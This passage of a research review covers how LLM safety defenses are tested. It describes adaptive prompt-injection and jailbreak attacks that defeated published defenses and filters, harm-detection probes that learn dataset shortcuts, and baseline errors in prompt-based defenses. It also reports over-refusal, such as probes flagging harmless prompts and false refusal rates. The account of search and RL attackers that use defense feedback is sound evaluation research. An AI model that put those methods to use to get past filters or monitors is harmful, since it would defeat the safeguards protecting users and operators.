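(The table omits earlier figures for RPO and StruQ. The 3.8% for circuit breakers is the average from the original test on Llama 3, and the first figure for Data Sentinel is also its designers' own. The second is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted. Meta-SecAlign is itself a retrained Llama model.)

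The fixed attack made some defenses look stronger than they were, but not all of them. It used an old template and succeeded in 30% of scenarios when Gemini had no defense. Spotlighting, Model Armor and PromptGuard hardly lowered that rate, which a designer could have discovered by testing the same model undefended, without an adaptive attack. PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely, and the adaptive attack revealed weaknesses in them that the fixed attack had missed.

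The choice of model can also hide the problem. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and no defense, the fixed attack never succeeded, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Even a defense that did nothing would have had a perfect score on GPT-5 Mini if tested with the fixed attack alone.

The attacker's knowledge of the defense made a moderate difference in the one case the team measured. On a Llama model protected by MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know MELON existed and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of the paper and code. Keeping MELON secret would therefore have stopped only a small part of the attacks.

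### How much the defenses slowed the search

The study was not designed to measure how much effort an attack takes, but its query counts give some idea. The table shows results for the search attack on two models. The query counts are medians over only the scenarios where the search succeeded, so they leave out the hardest scenarios. The last column shows how often the Gemini agent completed ordinary tasks with no attack present.

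| Defense | ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Queries | ASR, GPT-5 Mini | Queries | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 | 59% |
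| MELON | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 | 39% |

The median was only 13 to 46 queries, which suggests that most of the Gemini attacks took few resources. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. They believe that a larger budget, for example several searches in parallel, would also produce high rates on GPT-5 Mini. This prediction is plausible, but it is not one of their results.

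PIGuard was the most resistant defense on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74% without it. This is surprising because PIGuard was designed to reduce false alarms. *InjecGuard* (2024), which introduced PIGuard under its earlier name, reported better robustness than existing filters, and the limitation it discussed was whether its harmless test prompts were varied enough. Part of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking too much. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would keep their small advantage if tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

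### People against automated search

The team compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios that both attempted. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favors the people. Up to about 500 of them could try each scenario, and a success by any one of them counted. The automated search had only one run, and its results vary a lot from run to run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The results therefore show that a large group of people finds attacks that one automated run misses, but not that a typical person is better than the search.

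The 29 scenarios were also less varied than they might appear, because the competition used a single pair of tasks for each defense, one for the user and one for the attacker, and repeated that pair with different models. It did not include jailbreaks, so the earlier work by Li and colleagues remains the best evidence on human jailbreakers.

The share of submissions that succeeded is even harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Contestants scored more points for shorter prompts, so many of them probably kept submitting variations of an attack that already worked. MELON, by contrast, reduced the share from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, which suggests that it made attacks considerably harder to find. On GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, however,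 the share rose slightly with MELON.

### Why the original tests missed the attacks

Nasr and colleagues blame two habits: reusing fixed sets of prompts that worked on older models, and running a generic automated attack, such as GCG, with a relatively small computing budget and without adapting it to the defense. *MELON* (2025), for example, leaves out some specialized attacks on web agents on the grounds that they rarely worked or assumed an impractical threat model. This is a sensible way to choose among existing attacks, but it cannot show how well a defense withstands an attack designed for it.

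A larger budget alone would not fix the second habit. At its usual settings, GCG sends about 256,000 queries to a model to find one short suffix, while the search attack never used more than 800. The search still did well because it worked in ordinary language and used feedback from the defended system.

It is less certain how widespread these habits are. Nasr and colleagues write that most defenses for language models are no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks, and they consider the situation worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. They give examples, including eight works that relied on fixed prompts, but they did not count how many papers run adaptive attacks. Their claim is believable because the examples include work by large companies and several well-known defenses.

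The paper draws four lessons. Small tests with fixed prompts can mislead, and a defense whose only evidence is an ASR close to zero on a public benchmark often turns out to be easier to defeat than most. Automated attacks are useful, but surviving them is not enough to show robustness, and designers should not optimize against them. People still find attacks that programs miss, so companies should tell human attackers which defenses are in place. Automated judges can be wrong, and an attacker can exploit their mistakes.

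The more modest advice for academic researchers, who can rarely afford a competition, is to spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand, and to release code and a simple way for others to attack it.

### What the results can prove

The team picked its attacks after studying each defense. This is appropriate for testing a claim of robustness, because a real attacker would do the same, but it would be unfair in a comparison between defenses. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defenses, which they tested on different benchmarks. StruQ's 100% and PIGuard's 71%, for instance, come from different tasks and kinds of attack. The results of the search attack on AgentDojo are more comparable, because the attack and the scenarios were nearly the same for each defense.

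They also placed no firm limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defense is not truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day. This standard is reasonable when a designer claims that attacks fail, but less helpful to a company that wants to know how many attackers would give up. The query counts cover only the search attack. They would be a poor measure of the computing power needed for the reinforcement learning attack, which also has to train a model.

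Some of the attacks used information that a real attacker might not have. After each attempt on a filter, the search received the filter's confidence score. An attacker can get such scores for a filter like PIGuard by running a copy, but a hosted service could hide them. The reinforcement learning attack on the jailbreak defenses used the probabilities that the model gave to harmful text, which many services also hide. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends that tests of multi-turn attacks state whether the attacker could see such hidden signals. The human contestants got past the filters without this information, so the conclusion does not depend on it, but the exact rates might.

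The adaptive search could make 800 attempts, while the fixed AgentDojo template is a single attack, so some of the increase might come from repetition rather than adaptation. A better control would give a varied set of fixed attacks the same number of attempts. The low query counts on Gemini suggest that repetition is not the main explanation, but the study cannot separate the two effects.

The results also do not show that every kind of defense fails. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL, which make an agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text, because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The team points out that these defenses suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. That may be a good reason to exclude them, but it means the twelve failures cover only defenses that let the model read the attacker's text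 before deciding what to do.

Even with these limits, the results undermine the published claims. Readers usually take a low ASR as evidence that a defense will stop attackers in general, and for these defenses that inference was wrong.

### How designers responded

Several of the defenses' designers have accepted the results. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) still report an attack success rate of 1.9% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. But in a 2026 revision, they cite the re-test and write that their defense "cannot resist strong adaptive attacks". In their own experiments, a GCG attack on the defended 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 47.1% of the time.

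Two of these designers, with other colleagues, then built a successor. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, retrained the model Qwen3.6-27B so that its response to a document with an injection resembles its response to the same document without one. They compared this defense with Meta-SecAlign and with a third method based on reinforcement learning:

| Defense | Fixed attacks | Simple adaptive attack | Trained attacker |
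|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The trained attacker is PISmith, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack one defense. The simple adaptive attack only adjusts one of the fixed attacks to the model's message format. It does worse than the fixed attacks against every defense, partly because the fixed figure counts a success if any of six attacks works. A paper that reported only the first two columns could truthfully say that Meta-SecAlign had survived an adaptive attack with an ASR of 5.5%. The word "adaptive" therefore means little unless the reader knows how strong the attack was.

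The test of SecOPD itself is stronger than the one in the JBShield paper. The trained attacker almost always succeeds against the undefended model, and it does better against SecOPD than the fixed attacks do. Peng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker for each defense and gave it ten attempts per example. They acknowledge that future attacks may break SecOPD and that it does nothing against jailbreaks.

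Reported success rates vary even for fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues had reported 6.4% for Meta-SecAlign, while the later paper reported 28.9% on the same model and benchmark. The papers scored success differently, which may account for some of the gap.

Nasr and colleagues had argued that adversarial training works only if new attacks are optimized during training, as researchers had found with image classifiers. Another response, *SecPO* (2026), which Sitawarin co-wrote, describes a method that does this. An attacker model proposes several injections, a judge picks the one that works best on the current version of the model, and the model trains on it. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, which is affordable for a company but expensive for many university groups.

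At the end of October 2025, Meta, which makes PromptGuard, advised developers to limit by design what agents can do until research makes injections reliably detectable. The advice treats detection as unreliable, which is consistent with the re-test's results for all four filters, though it was not a direct reply to the re-test.

### Tests of the gap in 2026

Later studies also found higher success rates with adaptive attacks, but usually a smaller gap. He, Wang and colleagues re-tested seven of the twelve defenses on two small models in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). For each defense, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful of six adaptive ones. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. One of the adaptive attacks was a search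 with the same default settings that Nasr's team had used. Yet on Qwen3-4B, adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against the defenses that did best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign.

Even this smaller gap may be an overestimate. He and his colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but to save money they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, which they describe as vulnerable. If those cases were easier to attack, part of the gap comes from the choice of cases.

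*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) tested more capable models in 21 scenarios. Attacks by other language models succeeded at most 1% of the time on the first attempt, and between 8.3% and 19.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds to adapt. The tested models remembered nothing between rounds, so the attacker could not wear them down over a conversation. Here too, the attacker got more attempts and more chances to adapt at the same time, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed. Three different attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, which suggests that a test with only one automated attacker can miss many of them.

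The benchmark *AutoDojo* (2026), which two of PIGuard's designers helped build, generates new injections for each agent and defense. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. This is well below the 71% in the earlier re-test, though the model and the attacks were different. Five defenses kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often against all of them except Progent, which uses rules outside the model to restrict the agent's actions.

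A second study, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), also failed to break Progent. Its adaptive attack had an average ASR of 2.6%, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, as with JBShield. The researchers wrote the adaptive attack by hand from a single template, and they call the contrast with other defenses suggestive, not conclusive. Together, the two results make Progent more promising than the twelve, though neither study used the kind of trained attacker that broke Meta-SecAlign.

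Evidence on jailbreak defenses is scarcer. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two adaptive jailbreak attacks on HarmBench requests. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98% of requests without a defense, 97.9% with Meta's filter Llama Guard 3, and 93.4% with SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules for each request. The corresponding rates for X-Teaming were 50%, 39.9% and 35.2%. The defenses barely reduced the stronger attack's success rate and helped somewhat against the weaker one. The paper proposes a rival defense, so its researchers had a reason to show that existing ones fail, but their results agree with the earlier ones for RPO and circuit breakers.

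Fixed tests can also rank jailbreak defenses incorrectly. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), two prompt-based defenses had almost the same attack success rate under fixed attacks, but one was about twice as easy to defeat as the other under an adaptive attack.

Some designers now train an attacker against their own jailbreak defense before they publish. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes one such attacker, trained on 15 harmful requests and tested on 85 others. It had 40 attempts per request, in eight sessions of five, compared with 160 per test case in the reinforcement learning attack of 2025. It was also a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters. The test is still much better than replaying old prompts, but a low attack success rate would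 not show what a stronger attacker could do with more attempts.

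## Prompt classifiers that learn the dataset instead of the harm

Filters and probes that classify prompts can fail on ordinary prompts, without the determined attacks that defeated the defenses in the 2025 re-test. Teams usually build these classifiers using harmful and harmless prompts from different public datasets. The harmful prompts might come from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca or Dolly, which are collections of everyday instructions. Prompts from different datasets also differ in length, phrasing and format, so a classifier can score well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from, much as the Android malware detector partly learned which store an app came from.

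Teams usually test their classifiers on held-out prompts from the same datasets they trained on. A shortcut learned in training works equally well on those prompts, so the test does not expose it. In two papers, probes did much worse when tested on other datasets. This matters in practice because companies already use probes in commercial products.

### Near-perfect probes that miss new datasets

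Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes read the models' internal activity at the last token of the prompt. Probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset were always more than 98% accurate on the 20% of prompts held out from those datasets.

They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three datasets that were not in the training data. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, and Dolly only harmless ones. These are some of the shares that the probes classified correctly:

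| Model | Harmful training data | Familiar data | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 84.0% |

Even in its best result on new harmful data, 43.4%, the probe missed more than half of the requests. The high scores on Dolly are not reassuring, since a probe that never flagged anything would score 100% there.

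These misses might do limited damage in practice, because models refuse many plain requests from AdvBench and HarmBench anyway. But they are hard to explain if the probes detect harm. The probes may have learned grammatical form instead. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, so a probe could separate the training data fairly well by treating questions as harmful and commands as harmless.

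### The word-count baseline

Wang and colleagues compared their probes with naive Bayes, a decades-old method that only counts words. It estimates how common each word is in the harmful and the harmless training prompts, then adds up the evidence for a new prompt:

Score = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ log [P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless)], summed over the words w in the prompt

A positive score means the prompt is probably harmful. The researchers also ran versions that count pairs and triples of neighboring words. On familiar data, the method's accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets.

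This shows that the usual test is too easy, but not that probes rely on the same words. A probe could use more than vocabulary to detect harm and still score about the same as a word counter on data where counting words is enough. The comparison is most useful as a minimum standard. If a probe does not clearly outperform a word counter, its accuracy is no evidence that it uses anything more than vocabulary.

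Other teams have run similar baselines with mixed results. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a baseline that used only word patterns reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks. But in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-based classifier did significantly worse than a probe on the evaluation datasets. The task there was to detect conversations with serious consequences, which may have a less distinctive vocabulary than jailbreaks.

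XSTest is harder for classifiers that count words, because its harmful and harmless prompts share the same alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on four models, while the best text-only classifier had 0.73. So probes can learn more than vocabulary when vocabulary alone doesn't separate the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones.

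The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, which other researchers built differently. The probes had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84 there, against 0.64 for the text-only classifier. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

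Wang and colleagues also tested directly whether their probes responded to harmful content. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. In their example, a question about how to make a bomb becomes one about how to make bread, and only the last word changes. If nearly all the training prompts with this opening are harmful, a probe that relies on the opening phrase rather than the dangerous object will flag the question about bread.

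Most of the time, the probes flagged the rewritten prompts. Across three models and eight pairs of datasets, they correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewrites as harmless. (The paper's caption for these results describes the accuracy as high, but the numbers and the later analysis show the opposite.)

GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing the phrasing. The table shows the probes' accuracy at each stage, with Alpaca as the harmless training data:

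| Model | Harmful dataset | Original test | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

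Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on typical phrasing, which they call instructional patterns. They also found that probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which they attribute to trigger words such as "kill". A company that used such a probe to block prompts would reject many legitimate questions.

### What the rewriting test proves

The rewriting test shows that these probes did not depend mainly on harmful content. Other probes might still detect harm, and a model's internal activity might still contain information about it. The training data had few or no harmless prompts in the same form as the harmful ones, so a probe could fit the data about equally well by flagging harmful content or by flagging that form.

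The paraphrasing result is also weaker than it looks. The probes had already classified most harmful prompts from new datasets as harmless, so they may treat almost any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would have tested this. If the probes also classified those paraphrases as harmless, their high accuracy on the harmless paraphrases would be little evidence that they can tell harmless prompts from harmful ones.

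Some of the rewrites may also be unnatural. GPT-4o's instructions were to choose replacement words that sound or look like the originals, and they included "lauder clothes" as a substitute for laundering money. A probe's mistakes on such phrases are weak evidence of how it would handle prompts from real users.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models do recognize harm. When they asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% correctly on AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. This suggests the probes failed to use knowledge the models had. However, they did not report the same test for the rewrites or XSTest, where vocabulary and phrasing are misleading. A model could do well on the four standard datasets partly by relying on the same surface cues as the probes.

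The best evidence on whether better training data would help comes from work on prompt injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes meant to detect when an agent has just read an injected instruction. The usual training data take their harmless examples from other moments in the same attacked conversations. As a result, seven numbers about the conversation, such as its length and the current step, were enough to distinguish injected examples from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without any access to the model.

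Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example to the probes' training data: the same moment in a conversation without the injection, and a harmless notice formatted like the attack. They also added some attacks without the usual formatting. Across six models, the false alarm rate on the harmless notices fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. The probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% for the same type of classifier trained on the usual data. Probes can therefore learn to ignore a shortcut if the training data include harmless examples that share it.

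The improvement carried over only partly to new situations. When the harmless notices used other attack formats, the improved probes still flagged a median of 49% of them. In applications that were not in the training data, the probes caught 58% of attacks written in plain text at the default threshold, while the same classifier trained on the usual data caught 89%. A team would probably have to find and remove each shortcut separately.

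Jailbreak researchers can already use matched prompts. For example, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) trained on the matched pairs in JailbreakBench so that a prompt's topic would not predict whether it was harmful. But JailbreakBench has only 100 pairs, and they cover a small part of what users ask.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

The failures that Wang and colleagues found could be due to their small training sets, since each probe learned from only two datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password, so the results are not about jailbreaks alone. Fomin works at Zenity, an AI security company that may benefit from evidence that existing detectors are unreliable, but the code and datasets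 are public.

The standard test in this field is cross-validation. The tester mixes all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four parts and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has served as the test set. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) removes an entire dataset from training instead. For datasets D₁ to D_K, the result for dataset Dᵢ is:

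LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here f₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as accuracy. Fomin merged two very similar datasets, so the procedure trained 17 classifiers, each on 16 datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. An AUROC needs both kinds, so Fomin combined the predictions for all 17 before calculating it:

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Reported gap in points |
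|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The AUROCs for the smallest model imply a gap of nearly 17 points, so one of its figures may be wrong.)

Combining predictions may exaggerate the gap because it compares scores from 17 different classifiers, and the same score may mean different things from different classifiers. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

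The results for single datasets avoid this problem but are also poor. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench requests but only 42.8% of HarmBench requests when each dataset was left out of training, and it wrongly flagged 17.4% of emails in a harmless collection. On a dataset of injections hidden in the output of an agent's tools, the probe caught 98.9% with Llama 3.1 8B and none with Qwen3.5 2B. A company could not have predicted either result from the near-perfect cross-validation scores.

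The shortcut is especially easy when a dataset contains only malicious or only harmless prompts, because a classifier can get the label right just by recognizing the dataset. But such datasets don't explain the whole problem, since the average gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both.

LODO can be too lenient if two datasets resemble each other. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The good result on AdvBench therefore depended partly on similar HarmBench requests in the training data. A tester should leave out closely related datasets as a group.

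### How much of the gap comes from shortcuts

Fomin tested how easily a classifier could recognize datasets by training one to identify the source of each prompt from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into parts that are easier to interpret, the classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. With the unprocessed activity, which the main probe used, accuracy was 89.1%.

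This shows that information about the source is available, but not that the probes depend on it. Fomin looked for shortcuts among the 50 most influential autoencoder features by checking whether each feature's weight shrank sharply when one dataset was left out of training. Fourteen met this criterion, but removing them all changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. New datasets may also contain kinds of attack that are harder to detect, and LODO cannot distinguish this explanation from shortcuts.

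Seven standard remedies made little difference, changing the overall results on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the two kinds of prompt, and training the classifier so that the source could not be identified from its features. Deleting the 16 directions in the internal activity that best identified the dataset gave the worst result, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that information about the source and about harm partly overlaps, so removing one damages the other.

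In *Prompted to Discriminate*, a follow-up from the same company, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify it, then read the model's internal activity at the end of the instruction. In LODO tests on 13 datasets, this raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points. The gain was nearly the same when the instruction used the meaningless labels A and B instead of "malicious" and "benign".

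David and Fomin do not claim to have closed the gap, and detection remained uneven when false positives were limited to 1%. The instruction with meaningful labels raised detection of HarmBench requests on Llama from 24.2% to 44.8%, but on one set of password extraction attempts, detection with a Qwen model fell from 14.9% to 0.5%.

### Probes and text filters at equal false-positive rates

A weak probe may still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared the Llama probe with Meta's PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and with the Llama model itself when asked to judge each prompt. The probe was always tested on datasets left out of its training, with a threshold that matched its false-positive rate to that of each competitor. These are the detection rates:

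| Kind of attack | PromptGuard 2 | Probe (0.4% false positives) | Llama Guard 3 | Probe (3.0%) | Llama as judge | Probe (4.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Injections in outside text | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

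The probe beat Llama Guard 3 and the Llama judge on everything except plain harmful requests. It beat PromptGuard 2 only on those requests. The paper's summary says probes lead all three on injections in outside text, but its figures contradict this for PromptGuard 2.

The comparison may also favor the probe, because Fomin set its thresholds using the same harmless datasets used to measure false positives. A company must choose a threshold before knowing what its users will send. Llama Guard 3 is also meant to recognize harmful content, so its low scores on injections are not surprising.

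### Failure without an adversary

The probes in this section failed on old public prompts and harmless questions, without any adaptive attack. Learning the dataset is therefore a separate flaw from the lack of an adaptive attack, and it requires a different test. Fomin notes that LODO does not measure robustness against adaptive attackers, so a probe could pass it and still be easy to fool. An adaptive attack could succeed without revealing that the classifier depends on the source of its training data, and it would miss false alarms because the attacker sends only harmful requests.

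*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on published jailbreak prompts and deliberately excluded adaptive attackers. It set each threshold so that about 5% of harmless Dolly prompts would be flagged, then applied it to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. A simple probe flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. MTK, a more complex detector that compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, flagged 12% to 27%.

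Both detectors had used other Dolly prompts as harmless examples, and they gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so the resulting threshold was too low for real traffic. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the simple probe's average detection rate over 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2, and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna.

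Some failures were even larger than the averages showed. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.92 for one kind of jailbreak, a fixed template with a machine-generated suffix, but caught only 0.2% of these prompts at the 5% threshold. A windowed perplexity filter caught all of them. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced an eighth of MTK's reference prompts with examples of this attack, MTK caught 100% of these prompts, but its average detection rate for the other 11 kinds fell from 79% to 73%.

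## Prompt-based defenses and the choice of baseline

The simplest jailbreak defense is a sentence or two added to the prompt. Adding it takes almost no effort, so designers of more elaborate defenses should show that theirs work better. The prompt-based defense also needs a baseline, at least the same model with no defense. A badly chosen baseline can make a defense look much better than it is, even if the attacks and the judge are sound.

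*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, by Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (November 2026), avoids some baseline errors and makes others. The researchers tested training-free defenses on two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### The defenses and the test

Three defenses went through the full test:

- The self-reminder is a note after the user's message. It tells the model to decline harmful requests and to ignore instructions embedded in the message.
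- Spotlighting here marks the user's whole message as data, because a jailbreak contains no outside text to mark.
- The layered defense, which is the team's own, combines the other two with an output check. The same model rereads its response without the conversation that produced it, and a refusal replaces the response if the model finds it harmful.

The static test sent each of 300 HarmBench requests to the model once. In the adaptive test, another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote a prompt for each request, read the response and tried again, up to ten times. HarmBench's classifier judged the responses in both tests. The false refusal rates come from XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

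| Model and defense | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama, self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama, spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

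Bayoumi and colleagues deserve credit for attacking their own defense and for running the same attacker on the undefended models. But the attacker was weak: it had no information about which defense was in place, and it succeeded on fewer than half of the requests to the undefended Llama. On the same Llama model, the disguise template that Luo and Han also used on GPT-4o succeeded on all 100 JailbreakBench requests. The comparison is rough, because the requests differed and Bayoumi and colleagues ran compressed copies of their models, but a stronger attacker would probably exceed the adaptive figures in the table.

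### A benchmark that leaves nothing to improve

Bayoumi and colleagues first tried AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The undefended models complied with only 0.7% and 2.2% of those requests, so even a defense that did nothing would have looked nearly perfect. The researchers rightly set both benchmarks aside. They could instead have kept the requests and used a stronger attack, since the disguise template shows that JailbreakBench requests can leave plenty of room for a defense to improve on the baseline.

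When a model already refuses most attacks, a paper can credit the defense with the model's own refusals. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by reporting two numbers for each filter: the share of attacks it lets through and the final ASR. On Llama 3 8B, a perplexity filter let through every AutoDAN prompt, and the final ASR was 2% with or without the filter. Llama Guard, when used to check prompts, let through an average of 70% of prompts across nine attacks and lowered the average ASR only from 23.7% to 22.7%.

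A very low baseline also makes chance differences look important. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six open models on 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources. Four of the models refused all 100 with no defense. The paper then tested each model with each of five defenses, and the ASR rose in 11 of the 30 combinations. It concludes that defenses sometimes make models less safe.

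Five of those 11 increases are hard to attribute to the defense. They involve either a perplexity filter or Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. As described, both methods can only block prompts, so they cannot cause a jailbreak. The rise from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with Erase-and-Check probably reflects chance or some other difference between the runs. The largest increase, from an ASR of 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4, is more believable because it involves SmoothLLM, which alters the prompt. But this was the most extreme of 30 comparisons, and Pratap and colleagues did not adjust their significance test for the number of comparisons.

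### An easier attacker for the undefended model

The layered defense reduced the static ASR on Qwen from 34.0% to 9.7%, a cut of 71%. Under adaptive attack, the ASR fell from 74.3% to 45.0%, a cut of only 39%. These are the cuts for all three defenses:

| Model and defense | Cut in static ASR | Cut in adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, self-reminder | 31% | 19% |
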